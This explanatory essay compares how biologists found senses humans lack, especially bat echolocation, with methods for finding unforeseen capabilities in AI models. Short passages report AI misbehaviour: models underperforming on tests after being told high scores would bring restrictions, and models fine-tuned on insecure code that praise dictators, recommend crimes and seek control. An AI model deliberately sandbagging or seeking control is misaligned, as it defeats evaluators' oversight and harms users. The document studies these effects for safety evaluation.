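# Methods for finding capabilities in AI systems that evaluators have no concepts for

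## Senses, capabilities and what it means to have no concept for one

Capability evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do. Developers, government institutes and outside laboratories test large language models, the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, to learn how useful they are and whether they could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Whoever writes a benchmark must already have an ability in mind. For example, someone who writes a chemistry test knows what chemistry is and suspects that a model might be good at it. If nobody has thought of an ability, nobody writes a test for it. Such an ability is an unknown unknown, unlike an ability that has a name but whose level is uncertain.

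Very few tests are designed to find unknown unknowns. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 AI safety benchmarks by how well people understood the risk beforehand. Of these, 170 measure predefined, well-documented risks, 33 look for new instances of risks people already anticipate, and five cover problems that are familiar from other research but that safety testers tend to overlook. Only two could reveal something nobody had foreseen. One had language models write the test questions, and the other had several models interact. Risks are not quite the same as capabilities, but that difference is unlikely to account for so large an imbalance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the practical result. Developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after deploying a system, and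 current tests cannot show that a system lacks a particular harmful capability.

Biologists have faced a similar problem, because some animals have senses that humans lack. A sense here means a capacity to gain information from one kind of physical stimulus, through receptors specialised for it and used in the animal's normal life. Bats find their way by echo, some fish by electricity, and many birds partly by the Earth's magnetic field. People discovered these senses without having them, and often without knowing at first what they were looking for. The following text explains how they did it and how much of their method works on a neural network.

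### Three ways to lack the concept

Sometimes evaluators would understand a task if they saw it but have not thought of it. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, invent tasks and then attempt them. One was a variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. It had 17 clues, the researchers could find no copy of it online, and GPT-4o solved it. Anyone who reads the riddle can see at once what it demands, even though nobody had thought of setting it. This is the mildest way to lack a concept, because more imagination, or more computing time spent on inventing tasks, can produce the missing task.

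Evaluators have a harder task when a system picks up information that people cannot perceive. In "subliminal learning", researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers. The sequences never mention cats, but the student sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a lightweight training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves most of the model unchanged. That would limit how often the effect occurs, but the student would still have picked up something from the numbers that a human reader would have missed. A fondness for cats is more a habit than a skill, so the case is evidence of hidden information in text but only weak evidence that models have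 useful abilities built on it.

In the remaining case, the task and the input are familiar but the strategy has no name. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model which reaches the right answer in a non-human way isn't really competent. Their examples include small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. Such a network can contain a general method for adding but still fail on new sums, because memorised answers interfere with the method until further training removes them. An evaluator who saw only the scores would conclude that the network had no general method. Millière and Rathkopf expect that work of this kind may eventually produce new categories for machine cognition that fit machines better than the human ones. So far this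 is a prediction, and their own examples, which include addition, grammar and analogy, are all abilities with ordinary names.

### Braun's objection

In 1882 Viguier proposed that the Earth's magnetic field guides migrating animals. The ornithologist Fritz Braun answered in 1898 that people without a magnetic sense should not theorise about one. In the translation given in *Myths in magnetosensation* (Nimpf and Keays, 2022), Braun compared them to a member of "a blind species trying to come up with a theory of light" and concluded that it was epistemologically unacceptable to assume a sense essentially different from the human ones.

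Nimpf and Keays acknowledge that stubbornness doesn't fully explain this. A scientist who studies hearing can hear when the loudspeaker crackles, has a fair idea of where the sense organ must be, and can easily imagine what an animal does with sound. Scientists who study the magnetic sense have none of these advantages. Earth's magnetic field has a polarity, an intensity and an angle to the ground, and an animal might respond to any of these, possibly with different organs in different parts of its body.

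An observer can study a stimulus by measuring it, without having to feel it as Braun supposed. In 1965 Friedrich Merkel and Wolfgang Wiltschko changed the magnetic field around captive robins in the migration season and found that the birds' preferred heading shifted. They needed a way to control the field and a record of which way the birds moved. Physiologists had already done something similar with certain African and South American fish, using instruments to detect electric discharges too weak for a human hand to feel. A blind species could also build a light meter and notice that its neighbours stop bumping into things when the reading is high.

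Part of the objection still holds, because somebody has to think of building the meter. The philosopher Brian Keeley (2013) points out in *Nonhuman Animal Senses* that Aristotle took the five familiar senses to be the only possible ones for any animal. Aristotle knew the torpedo, a ray whose shock numbs a fisherman's arms through the net, but he had no concept of electricity and could conclude only that the animal was very odd. Viguier was better placed only because physicists had by then described the Earth's magnetic field. An instrument makes up for a missing sense but not for a missing concept, and in biology the concept has usually come from physics.

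### When an animal has a sense

Keeley holds that responding to a stimulus humans cannot feel is necessary, but far from sufficient, for crediting an animal with a new sense. In 1917 George Parker and Anne van Heusen reported that blindfolded catfish react to a metal rod at a distance, but to glass and wooden rods only on contact. They traced the reaction to the weak current that metal produces in water. As Keeley recounts, they did not claim that catfish have an electric sense, because the current might have been overstimulating the taste buds, much as a battery tingles on a human tongue. Humans likewise notice strong acid on the skin because it damages them, but nobody credits them with an acid sense.

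Biologists distinguish detection, which means responding to a stimulus by any means, from reception, which means responding through a system of structures dedicated to that stimulus. A person who sees a bar of iron glowing red and infers that it's hot has detected heat with eyes that evolved for something else.

In a paper of 2002 Keeley turned this into four conditions, which Gray (2012), in *On the Nature of the Senses*, sets out in order:

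1. Physics identifies a class of energy that an animal could in principle sense.
2. Neurobiology finds an organ that responds to that energy and has the right connections to the nervous system.
3. Behavioural study confirms that the animal acts on what the organ registers, which excludes leftover organs that no longer do anything.
4. Evolutionary biology shows that responding to this stimulus is what the organ is for.

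Gray objects that biologists don't count senses this way. A pit viper's eyes and the heat-sensing pits below them respond to different ranges of the same electromagnetic radiation, so they would be one sense if classified by physical stimulus, but biologists count two. The vampire bat may pose the opposite problem, since a single organ responds to both radiated heat and heat by contact. These are good objections to using the conditions to tell one sense from another, but they matter much less for deciding whether an animal that reacts to something has a sense for it at all, which is the relevant use here. The catfish researchers' caution on that question still looks right.

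### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A separate program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers recalculate these lists, mixing in information from other tokens. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks the next token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

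During training, a network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this many times produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it follows instructions or declines certain requests. They mostly don't program its abilities by hand. A network learns to handle grammar because that makes text easier to predict, and nobody has a list of the other abilities it learned for the same reason.

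With access to the weights, an evaluator can read every activation, change any of them and run the same input again. Physiologists have never had this much access to an animal, so the part of Braun's complaint about feeling the stimulus mostly does not apply here. Keeley's first condition is the problem, because biologists have a short list of energies from physics, but there is no such list of the patterns that a block of text might contain.

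### What a model does and what it can do

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a formal definition of a capability that corresponds roughly to Keeley's behavioural condition. Take a model $M$, a range of questions $Q$ and a range of ways $P$ to word the prompt. Let $m$ be a score for how well the model does on one question $q$ under one wording $p$. The model has the capability if its average score reaches a baseline $\tau$ and stays clearly above it,

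$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau,$$

and if small changes of wording don't destroy the result. This excludes lucky hits. It also brings back the original problem, because nobody can write down $m$ without first deciding which ability to score.

A high average score can still mislead. A model told to answer 12 to whatever comes next will give the right sum for 7 + 5 without adding anything, and a network with a big enough table of memorised sums could pass a whole arithmetic test without adding. Evidence of a mechanism helps here. The mechanism would be a part of the network that produces the performance, so that removing it ruins this performance and leaves others mostly intact. Such a part is the closest equivalent to Keeley's organ. Finding a suggestive part is not enough, because, as Millière and Rathkopf caution, researchers can decode a pattern from a network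 even when the pattern contributes little to what the network does.

Keeley's requirement of natural use is poorly suited to AI systems. An electric discharge near a person's eye makes them see a flash of light, and biologists rightly don't call that an electric sense. But if a model writes working attack software only after some bizarre prompt, the evaluator has to count that as a capability, because anybody can type the prompt. A capability is therefore something a model can do under at least some conditions, whether or not it does so by default. Behaviour is what the model does on given inputs.

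*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single success or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models track grammar. Asking a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", often gives worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Answering the question also requires the ability to judge sentences, which a model can lack even when it handles the grammar correctly. Test conditions can also cause failure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes experiments in which models scored below their usual level after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

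Evaluators respond with elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, changes to a model's activations or further training to get the model to show a capability it has. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *The Master Key Hypothesis* treats an ability that needs further training as absent from the model. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a short round of fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already had or may add a new one.

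But elicitation needs a target. The evaluator improves the prompt until the chemistry score stops rising, and so must have thought of chemistry. To find an ability that nobody has thought of, an investigator has to start somewhere else, and biologists and AI researchers have tried these starting points:

- performance that the known senses or skills of an animal or model do not explain;
- structure with no known function, such as an odd organ or an unlabelled pattern in a network's activations;
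- removal, also called ablation, in which the investigator blocks one part of an animal, an input or a network and sees what fails;
- stimulation, in which the investigator applies a stimulus to an animal, or pushes a network's activations in some direction, and watches for any response;
- open-ended testing, which generates tasks in bulk without a list of abilities to work from;
- comparison of relatives, whether two species of snake or two versions of a model, to find what one has and the other lacks.

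## How bat echolocation was found by removing senses one at a time

Bats find objects by listening for the echoes of their own cries. Biologists discovered this ability, called echolocation, by removing bats' senses one at a time, in a search that ran from 1793 to 1941. Two naturalists identified the ear as the organ involved within a few years, but it took most of the remaining time to find out what the ear was detecting.

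### Spallanzani's eliminations

According to the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar*, the Italian physiologist Lazzaro Spallanzani noticed that his owls flew into the walls in total darkness, but his bats flew as usual. Owls see well in poor light, so either bats could see by light too faint even for owls, or they weren't relying on their eyes.

Spallanzani put small hoods on the bats, and they blundered into things or stopped flying. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Vespertilio*, an entry from around 1800, records that a hood of very light material had the same effect, and Spallanzani concluded that the hood was hampering the bats in some way unrelated to light. (A hood can also cover the ears, which may well have been the reason.) He then glued their eyes shut, and in the end burned the eyes with a hot wire or cut them out. Once the blinded bats had recovered, they flew as well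 as before. According to the University of Bristol account, they also chose rough stones over smooth ones to hang from, and after he released them they came back from a night's hunting full of insects.

Spallanzani next tested the other senses. According to a popular natural history quoted in Maxim's *A New System for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1912), he varnished a blinded bat to deaden its sense of touch, plugged its ears with wax, fixed bits of sponge soaked in musk or camphor in front of its nostrils, and removed its tongue. The University of Bristol notes that he also tried a coat of flour paste. The bats still dodged obstacles. In 1794, having ruled out all five senses, he suggested in print that bats might have a sixth that people lack.

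An argument by elimination fails if any of its negative results is wrong, and one of these was.

### Wax plugs and brass tubes

Charles Jurine, a naturalist in Geneva, repeated the work. The 1798 report on Jurine's *Experiments on bats deprived of sight* describes willow twigs three feet long, set six inches apart across a room. Blinded bats slipped between them at an angle without touching them. Jurine then dissected some bats and found a very large organ of hearing with a rich supply of nerves, so he tried plugging the ears of others. The first bat pulled out its cotton plugs. He then used a paste of turpentine and wax, which stayed in, and the bat flew badly.

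In one trial, he packed a horseshoe bat's ears with wet tinder. The bat managed fairly well while it could still see, but after he blinded it, it hit the ceiling and the twigs. Sight had been making up for the lost hearing, so an experimenter who plugged the ears of sighted bats in a lit room might have concluded that hearing didn't matter.

A simpler cause of Spallanzani's mistake was probably that his earplugs leaked, which made hearing seem unnecessary. The Dutch zoologist Sven Dijkgraaf, in *Die Sinneswelt der Fledermäuse* (1946), describes putting small wads of greased cotton into bats' ears. As long as the wads left a gap, the bats flew normally. When he added enough cotton to close the canal, their wings began to hit things. One bat that he thought was deaf kept swerving slightly just before it reached the wall, and he found that one of its plugs had worked loose.

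Jurine's bats may have flown badly because the wax in their ears hurt, rather than because they could not hear. Jurine had some evidence against this. A bat with its ears bound up flew very badly, but one with its ears sewn up, which must have hurt more, flew very well (presumably because the stitches let sound through). Spallanzani ran a much better test, using wax plugs that held tiny brass tubes. Oxford University Press' *Echolocation*, a textbook supplement, reports that bats with hollow tubes flew normally, while bats with wax-filled tubes lost their way. Discomfort could not explain the difference, because both groups had the same metal and wax in their ears and only the hollow tubes let sound in.

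An operation that removes a sense always affects the animal in several ways at once. The control in a removal experiment repeats all of those effects except the one being tested.

The tubes showed that bats need their hearing to avoid obstacles in the dark. They also contradicted the original suggestion of a new sense, because the information came through an organ that humans have too. But nobody could say what the bats were hearing, since walls and silk threads make no noise and the bats seemed silent apart from the flutter of their wings. In terms of Keeley's conditions, Spallanzani and Jurine had identified an organ and a behaviour but not a stimulus, and blocking the ears more carefully would not have revealed one. Removing part of a neural network can likewise show that the part matters, but not what it responds to.

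Spallanzani and Jurine were also unlucky in the species they studied. Some free-tailed bats call at pitches people can hear, and Donald Griffin, the American zoologist who later solved the problem, thought the two men would have discovered echolocation in the 1790s if they had watched those bats (in *Bat Echolocation Research*, edited by Brigham, Kalko and colleagues, 2004). Oilbirds, which nest in South American caves, would have worked too. Alexander von Humboldt heard them clicking as they flew around a cave in Venezuela, and *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets* suggests that these audible clicks were the clue Spallanzani lacked.

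### Why the touch theory lasted

In 1795 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier rejected the idea of a sixth sense and proposed that bats navigate by touch. He thought that air piles up between a moving wing and a nearby object, and that the wing can feel the pressure. Cuvier did no experiments, and Spallanzani's varnished bats were evidence against his theory, but it remained dominant for more than a century. In an 1834 treatise on the hand, the anatomist Charles Bell stated as fact that nerves in the wing guide the bat "when both eyes and ears fail".

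Cuvier's reputation explains part of this. Dijkgraaf adds that Spallanzani ran many new experiments and became firmly convinced of Jurine's view but never published them, so few people knew that the two men agreed. The touch theory was also easier to believe. It required only that bats have a very sensitive sense of touch, while Jurine's result meant that an animal that seemed silent found silent objects by listening. The Oxford University Press supplement says that there was no general understanding that animals might have sensory abilities humans lack. That is a little too strong, because Spallanzani had suggested exactly this, although he had wrongly ruled out the ear.

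Cuvier was partly right that bats sense with their wings. Innovations Report's *Bats Use Touch Receptors on Wings to Fly, Catch Prey, Study Finds* describes preliminary work by the neurobiologist John Zook, which suggests that touch receptors on the wing help a bat hold its altitude and catch insects in mid-air. Varnishing a bat and watching for collisions might not reveal this. If removing a sense doesn't change the performance being measured, the sense may still matter for something else the animal does.

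### Hahn counts, Maxim guesses, Hartridge proposes

Walter Hahn, an American zoologist, took up the problem in 1908, apparently without knowing of Jurine. He strung a row of vertical iron wires across a room and counted how often bats' wings touched them, which gave him a number in place of a judgement about whether a bat "flew badly". He then disabled the senses one at a time. Vaseline on the wings made no difference, according to the University of Bristol, and only the loss of hearing raised the count much. Hahn attributed the bats' sixth sense to the inner ear. Almost nobody took notice, and Dijkgraaf thought this was probably because Hahn could not explain what he had found.

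Hiram Maxim, an engineer and inventor, suggested that bats navigate by echoes but misidentified the organs involved. Shortly after the *Titanic* sank in 1912, he proposed that ships could detect icebergs as bats detect walls, by sending out waves and timing their return. He thought that a bat made the waves by beating its wings ten or twelve times a second, too slowly for people to hear, and felt the echoes with the leaf-like growths on its face. He wrote, "We know it must be true because it cannot be otherwise."

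Maxim's mistake came from the natural history his pamphlet relied on. It still reported the negative result of Spallanzani's first ear-plugging test, 118 years after Spallanzani published it. The result was wrong, but it led Maxim to believe that science had ruled out the ears. He also mentioned in passing that only about half of mankind can hear the voice of a bat, so he knew about the emitted sound. But he was thinking about ships, and he dismissed very high notes because they do not carry far at sea.

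In 1920 the English physiologist Hamilton Hartridge proposed that bats emit high-pitched sounds and listen for the echoes. The pitch matters because an object reflects little sound if it is much smaller than the wavelength. The wavelength is

$$\lambda = \frac{v}{f},$$

where $v$ is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second in air, and $f$ is the frequency. Maxim's twelve beats a second give waves about 28 metres long, which would wash around a wire or a twig and return almost nothing. At 50,000 vibrations a second (50 kilohertz) the wavelength is 7 millimetres. People hear nothing above about 20 kilohertz, so Hartridge's idea also explained why the bats seemed silent. But it remained a conjecture. As *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* notes, nobody could test it until someone built a detector for ultrasound, meaning sound too high for human ears.

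### A detector built for insects

George Washington Pierce, a physicist at Harvard, built a device that made ultrasonic sound audible, though not to study bats. The Harvard Crimson's *Supersonic Sounds in Nature* (1934) lists the expected benefits of his research as communication between ships, detection of approaching vessels and measurement of ocean depth. It also describes him investigating the high-pitched noises of insects and small animals. Pierce had modified a radio receiver to combine the signal from a microphone with a steady signal of nearby frequency. This produced a tone at the difference between the two frequencies, which was low enough to hear. A 50-kilohertz cry combined with a 48-kilohertz signal, for example, gives a tone of 2 kilohertz.

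Griffin was then an undergraduate who put numbered bands on bats to track their migrations. He had read about Spallanzani but not Hartridge. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Griffin (1998) recalls that two acquaintances told him to try Pierce's machine, and that without them he might never have heard of Pierce. When he brought in some bats, the machine clicked and rattled whenever they were active.

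But the detector picked up very little when the bats flew around the room, even though flight is when a bat most needs to avoid things. Pierce and Griffin therefore reported in 1938 that bats produce ultrasound, but were careful not to conclude that bats steer by it, which was reasonable given their evidence. They didn't yet know that a bat projects its cries forward in a beam and that Pierce's horn also picked up sound mainly from straight ahead. A bat crossing the room was seldom in line with the horn.

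### Sealed ears and sealed mouths

Griffin went back to the problem with Robert Galambos, a fellow student who was studying hearing. They aimed the horn directly at a bat flying towards it and detected the cries that had been missing before. Galambos also recorded electrical responses from bats' inner ears at frequencies up to 90 kilohertz, so bats' ears could detect their own cries.

For the flight tests they used a version of Hahn's wires. In the radio talk *Catching Up With Nature*, the engineer Charles Kettering described a soundproof room with steel wires running from floor to ceiling, a foot apart. Normal bats hit the wires 36.5% of the time, which made it necessary to count the hits. Covering the bats' eyes made little difference. According to *Visual cues enhance obstacle avoidance*, some bats that had seemed to steer by sight did better without it. Blocking the bats' ears disoriented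 them.

Then Griffin and Galambos left the ears open, tied the mouth shut and sealed it with collodion, a liquid that dries to a tough film. These bats could still hear but were completely lost. When a tiny crack opened in the film, they could find their way again.

Either result alone leaves several explanations standing. Together with a test of the wings, they leave one:

| Proposed explanation | Wings numbed | Ears blocked | Mouth sealed |
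|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure felt by the wings | Bat collides | No effect | No effect |
| Noises from the surroundings | No effect | Bat collides | No effect |
| Echoes of the wingbeat, heard by the ears | No effect | Bat collides | No effect |
| Echoes of cries from the mouth | No effect | Bat collides | Bat collides |
| What experimenters observed | No effect | Bat collides | Bat collides |

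Dijkgraaf made the observation about the wings when he cut the nerves in bats' arms under ether and found that they steered as well as before. He was working in the occupied Netherlands and had no news of the Harvard experiments. A bat with a sealed mouth might fly badly only because it is choking or upset, so he fitted bats with a paper muzzle that had air holes at the back and a lid at the front. They flew normally with the lid open, clipped obstacles with it closed, and flew normally again as soon as he reopened it. Some bats fell asleep with the lid shut, so it can't have distressed them much.

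Dijkgraaf inferred echolocation without a detector. In a quiet room at night, he heard a faint ticking from his bats and noticed that it sped up as they neared an obstacle. He reasoned that if bats hear silent objects, they must be hearing reflected sound, and that in a silent room only the bat could be the source. Spallanzani could in principle have made the same argument in 1794. The detector was still needed to show that most of the sound was ultrasonic, and it made the cries easy to demonstrate. But part of what had been missing was the idea of looking for a sound that the bat makes itself.

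A detector also limits what its user can find. In the volume by Brigham and colleagues, Griffin describes an "apparatus threshold", a loudness below which the equipment misses sounds that an animal may hear well. Small fruit bats of the genus *Carollia* make very quiet cries, and he writes that if he, Pierce and Galambos had studied only *Carollia* in the 1930s, they would never have discovered ultrasonic cries.

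### What the wires did not measure

In 1951 Griffin took his equipment outdoors, including an oscilloscope to display the sound waves. He couldn't watch the bat and the screen at once, so he wired the microphone into a portable radio and listened. Indoors, bats had roughly doubled their rate of calling as they approached a wire. Outdoors, big brown bats chasing insects raised it ten- or twentyfold, until the clicks ran together into a buzz. They did the same for pebbles he tossed into the air. Maxim had supposed that bats follow the vibrations of an insect's wings, but pebbles produce no such vibrations, so the bats must have been tracking them by echo.

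Biologists are still finding new ways that bats use echoes. The University of Bristol's *Discovery of bats' remarkable navigation strategy revealed in new study* (2026) describes an experiment in which wild pipistrelles flew down an eight-metre corridor lined with 8,000 artificial leaves. The researchers moved the leaves to change how fast the echoes streamed past the bats, and found that bats use this flow to judge their own speed.

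Griffin wrote in 1983 that he and his colleagues had always thought of echolocation as a collision warning system. They thought a small insect could not possibly return an echo loud enough for a fast-moving bat to hear, and their "scientific imaginations had simply failed to consider" that bats might hunt this way. There had been evidence since the 1790s, when Spallanzani's blinded bats came back full of insects. But from Hahn onwards the standard test was a row of wires, which didn't measure whether a bat could also catch a moth.

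## Model performance that its known inputs and skills do not explain

Spallanzani started with bats that avoided the walls of a room too dark for them to see. An anomaly of this kind is a gap between how well an animal or a model does and how well its known cues and skills predict that it should do:

$$\text{anomaly} = \text{observed score} - \text{predicted score}$$

The investigator predicts the model's score from the cues they have thought of, then measures the real score. A difference can come from a new ability or from an ordinary cue that somebody overlooked, so the investigator checks whether any known cue could explain it. If a gap remains, degrading the input, for example by blurring a picture or cutting it into pieces, can help show where the information is.

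### Reading recorded race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) went through all of these steps in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Earlier research had found that networks trained to diagnose disease from chest X-rays label sick patients as healthy more often in some groups, including Black patients. One possible reason was that the networks could identify a patient's race from the image, which radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. The researchers used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category, distinct from genetic ancestry.

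They trained networks to predict this label and scored them by AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a network gives a random patient from a racial group a higher score for belonging to that group than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, even when the images came from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

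Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested the radiologists' belief in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, by showing 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists with more than ten years' experience. The radiologists did fairly well at naming the patient's sex but only slightly better than chance at naming race. On the same images, a simple readout from a network trained without race labels scored 0.78 for Black patients. The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, because the researchers trained the readout on labelled examples but gave the radiologists no practice. A person who studied thousands of labelled X-rays might also learn to identify race.

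Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations. In some tests, they gave a simple model only the suspected cue, and a low score meant the cue was too weak to explain the result. In others, they removed the cue from the images, and a high score meant the network did not need it.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Cue alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Cues alone (mammogram networks scored 0.81) | 0.61 |
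| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Disease | Only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Bone density | Brightest parts of the image clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | All cues together, without the image | 0.64 to 0.65 |

For chest X-rays, the last row gives the best estimate of the predicted score, and it leaves an anomaly of about 0.3. One result that fits less well is that a network trained on a set balanced for disease scored only 0.75. Balancing usually means discarding images, so a shortage of training data may explain the drop, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest.

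Next, the researchers degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. The networks kept scoring well on low-pass images until these were very blurred, and on high-pass images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays. When the researchers cut each image into a three-by-three grid, a single square was usually enough for almost the full score. The networks also beat chance on images shrunk to four pixels by four.

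These tests did not find the cue, but they showed that most regions hold enough of the information to replace the others. This makes the cue hard to find by blocking one region at a time, a method that works when a single region holds the information.

### What the networks may be using

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, degraded the images further, keeping only a count of the pixels of each shade of grey. The best model given only these counts still reached 0.77 in identifying self-reported race. Body build may explain some of this performance, because a larger body changes the mix of greys.

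The greys in an X-ray also depend on the machine and its settings. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites William Lotter's 2024 finding that technical factors contribute a lot to race prediction. One such factor is the view position, the direction from which the machine takes the image. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from the front, and others standing up, from behind. If patients of one race are more often very ill on arrival, the view becomes a clue to race that has nothing to do with anatomy.

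When Burns and colleagues used images from one model of scanner, at one voltage and within a narrow range of exposures, networks that saw whole images still scored 0.99. This is good evidence that scanner settings were not the main cue, but the images included both front-to-back and back-to-front views, so view position could still have been.

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether the area around the lungs helps a network predict race. They fitted a readout for race to a network trained for diagnosis, and it scored 0.62 on images from a different hospital. The score fell to 0.59 when they cropped the images to the lungs and to 0.57 when they blacked out everything outside the lungs. Neither change made much difference on images from the original hospital. The area around the lungs therefore seems to supply some of the signal that carries over between hospitals.

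In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for the cue. Their system has AI models propose differences between two sets of X-rays and then rank the proposals. They gave it the X-rays that a race classifier had most confidently labelled White and those it had most confidently labelled Asian. The highest-ranked differences were mostly about medical devices, such as where the tip of an implanted catheter lay, and how sick the patients looked. They conclude that race prediction rests largely on non-biological factors.

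This goes further than their evidence. A difference between two sets of images need not be the one the classifier uses, and a catheter tip can't be in every square of the grid. RadDiff is also limited as a way to find unknown abilities because it can only propose differences that radiologists have words for. Its first choice was right 47% of the time on a benchmark of 57 known differences, but no benchmark of this kind could include a difference that nobody can describe.

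Heart ultrasound is the clearest case of an anomaly that mostly disappeared. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos at several institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to depend on other patient characteristics that vary with race. For chest X-rays, the way hospitals take the images seems to explain part of the effect, and the rest appears to be still unexplained.

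In the X-ray studies, the researchers had no idea what cue the models used, but they had the concept of race and a reason to test for it. The studies therefore didn't uncover an unknown unknown in the full sense.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, first reported by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, is an anomaly in what a model learns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* tests a version that keeps only the teacher model's outputs that consist entirely of three-digit numbers and the separators between them, then trains the student on 10,000 of them. Judging by known cues, the student's taste in animals should not change. The researchers measure the change by asking the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

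One student model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training on a teacher's numbers and 50.4% afterwards. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reproduced the transfer with a control that rules out a general effect of training on numbers. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to the points in a sequence where a teacher with the trait and a model without it would choose different digits. When they left those digits out of the training, the effect disappeared.

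The student usually needs to share a base model with the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer as most consistent in that case, although recent work has also found it between different models when the teacher's training examples cover a broad range of subjects. The shared base probably matters because of accidental links inside a network. If strengthening a model's preference for wolves also makes it slightly more likely to write certain digits, then training a copy of that model to write those digits may strengthen its preference for wolves. These links would differ in another model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports evidence for this explanation. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma, a Google model, and 1.3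 times as strong in Meta's Llama.

The effect is also easy to miss. In the wolf result, the student had the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. When tested without that prompt, the same student named wolves 12.9% of the time, which is hardly an anomaly. The researchers also knew which animal to count because they had chosen it. An evaluator who received the student with no explanation would have had little reason to ask about wolves.

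### A side effect of training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. The effect largely went away when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, and the model must have been responding to something about the context.

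Researchers seem to have found this behaviour by accident, when somebody asked a model trained on bad code about things other than programming. An evaluator who made the obvious prediction, that training on bad code would produce bad code, would have tested only the model's programming and missed it.

To find the behaviour beforehand, a search would need a way to suggest it, bring it out if it was rare, and recognise it. Methods that only send prompts and read the answers do not appear to have done this without a hint. The evidence is stronger for methods that look inside a network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small group of directions in the activations that exists before the harmful training. Blocking those directions during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Pushing the activations of an untouched model along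 them raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. According to work summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), different harmful training sets also lead to much the same internal change.

So the structure was already there, and an investigator could in principle have found it first. But these researchers already knew what they were looking for, and so did those who later amplified the difference between the model before and after training to bring the behaviour out. It is much easier to explain a surprising behaviour once it is known than to predict it. A better test would be to try each method on a training set with a side effect that only the organisers know.

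Even the size of this anomaly is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A single score would also hide differences in the kind of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations.

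### Using prediction errors as a detector

People noticed these anomalies because they had an expectation, usually an informal one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to write down an expectation for every task. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and sources of difficulty such as task length. A language model rates a task's demands on each scale from 0 to 5 or above. A puzzle about someone's false belief might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

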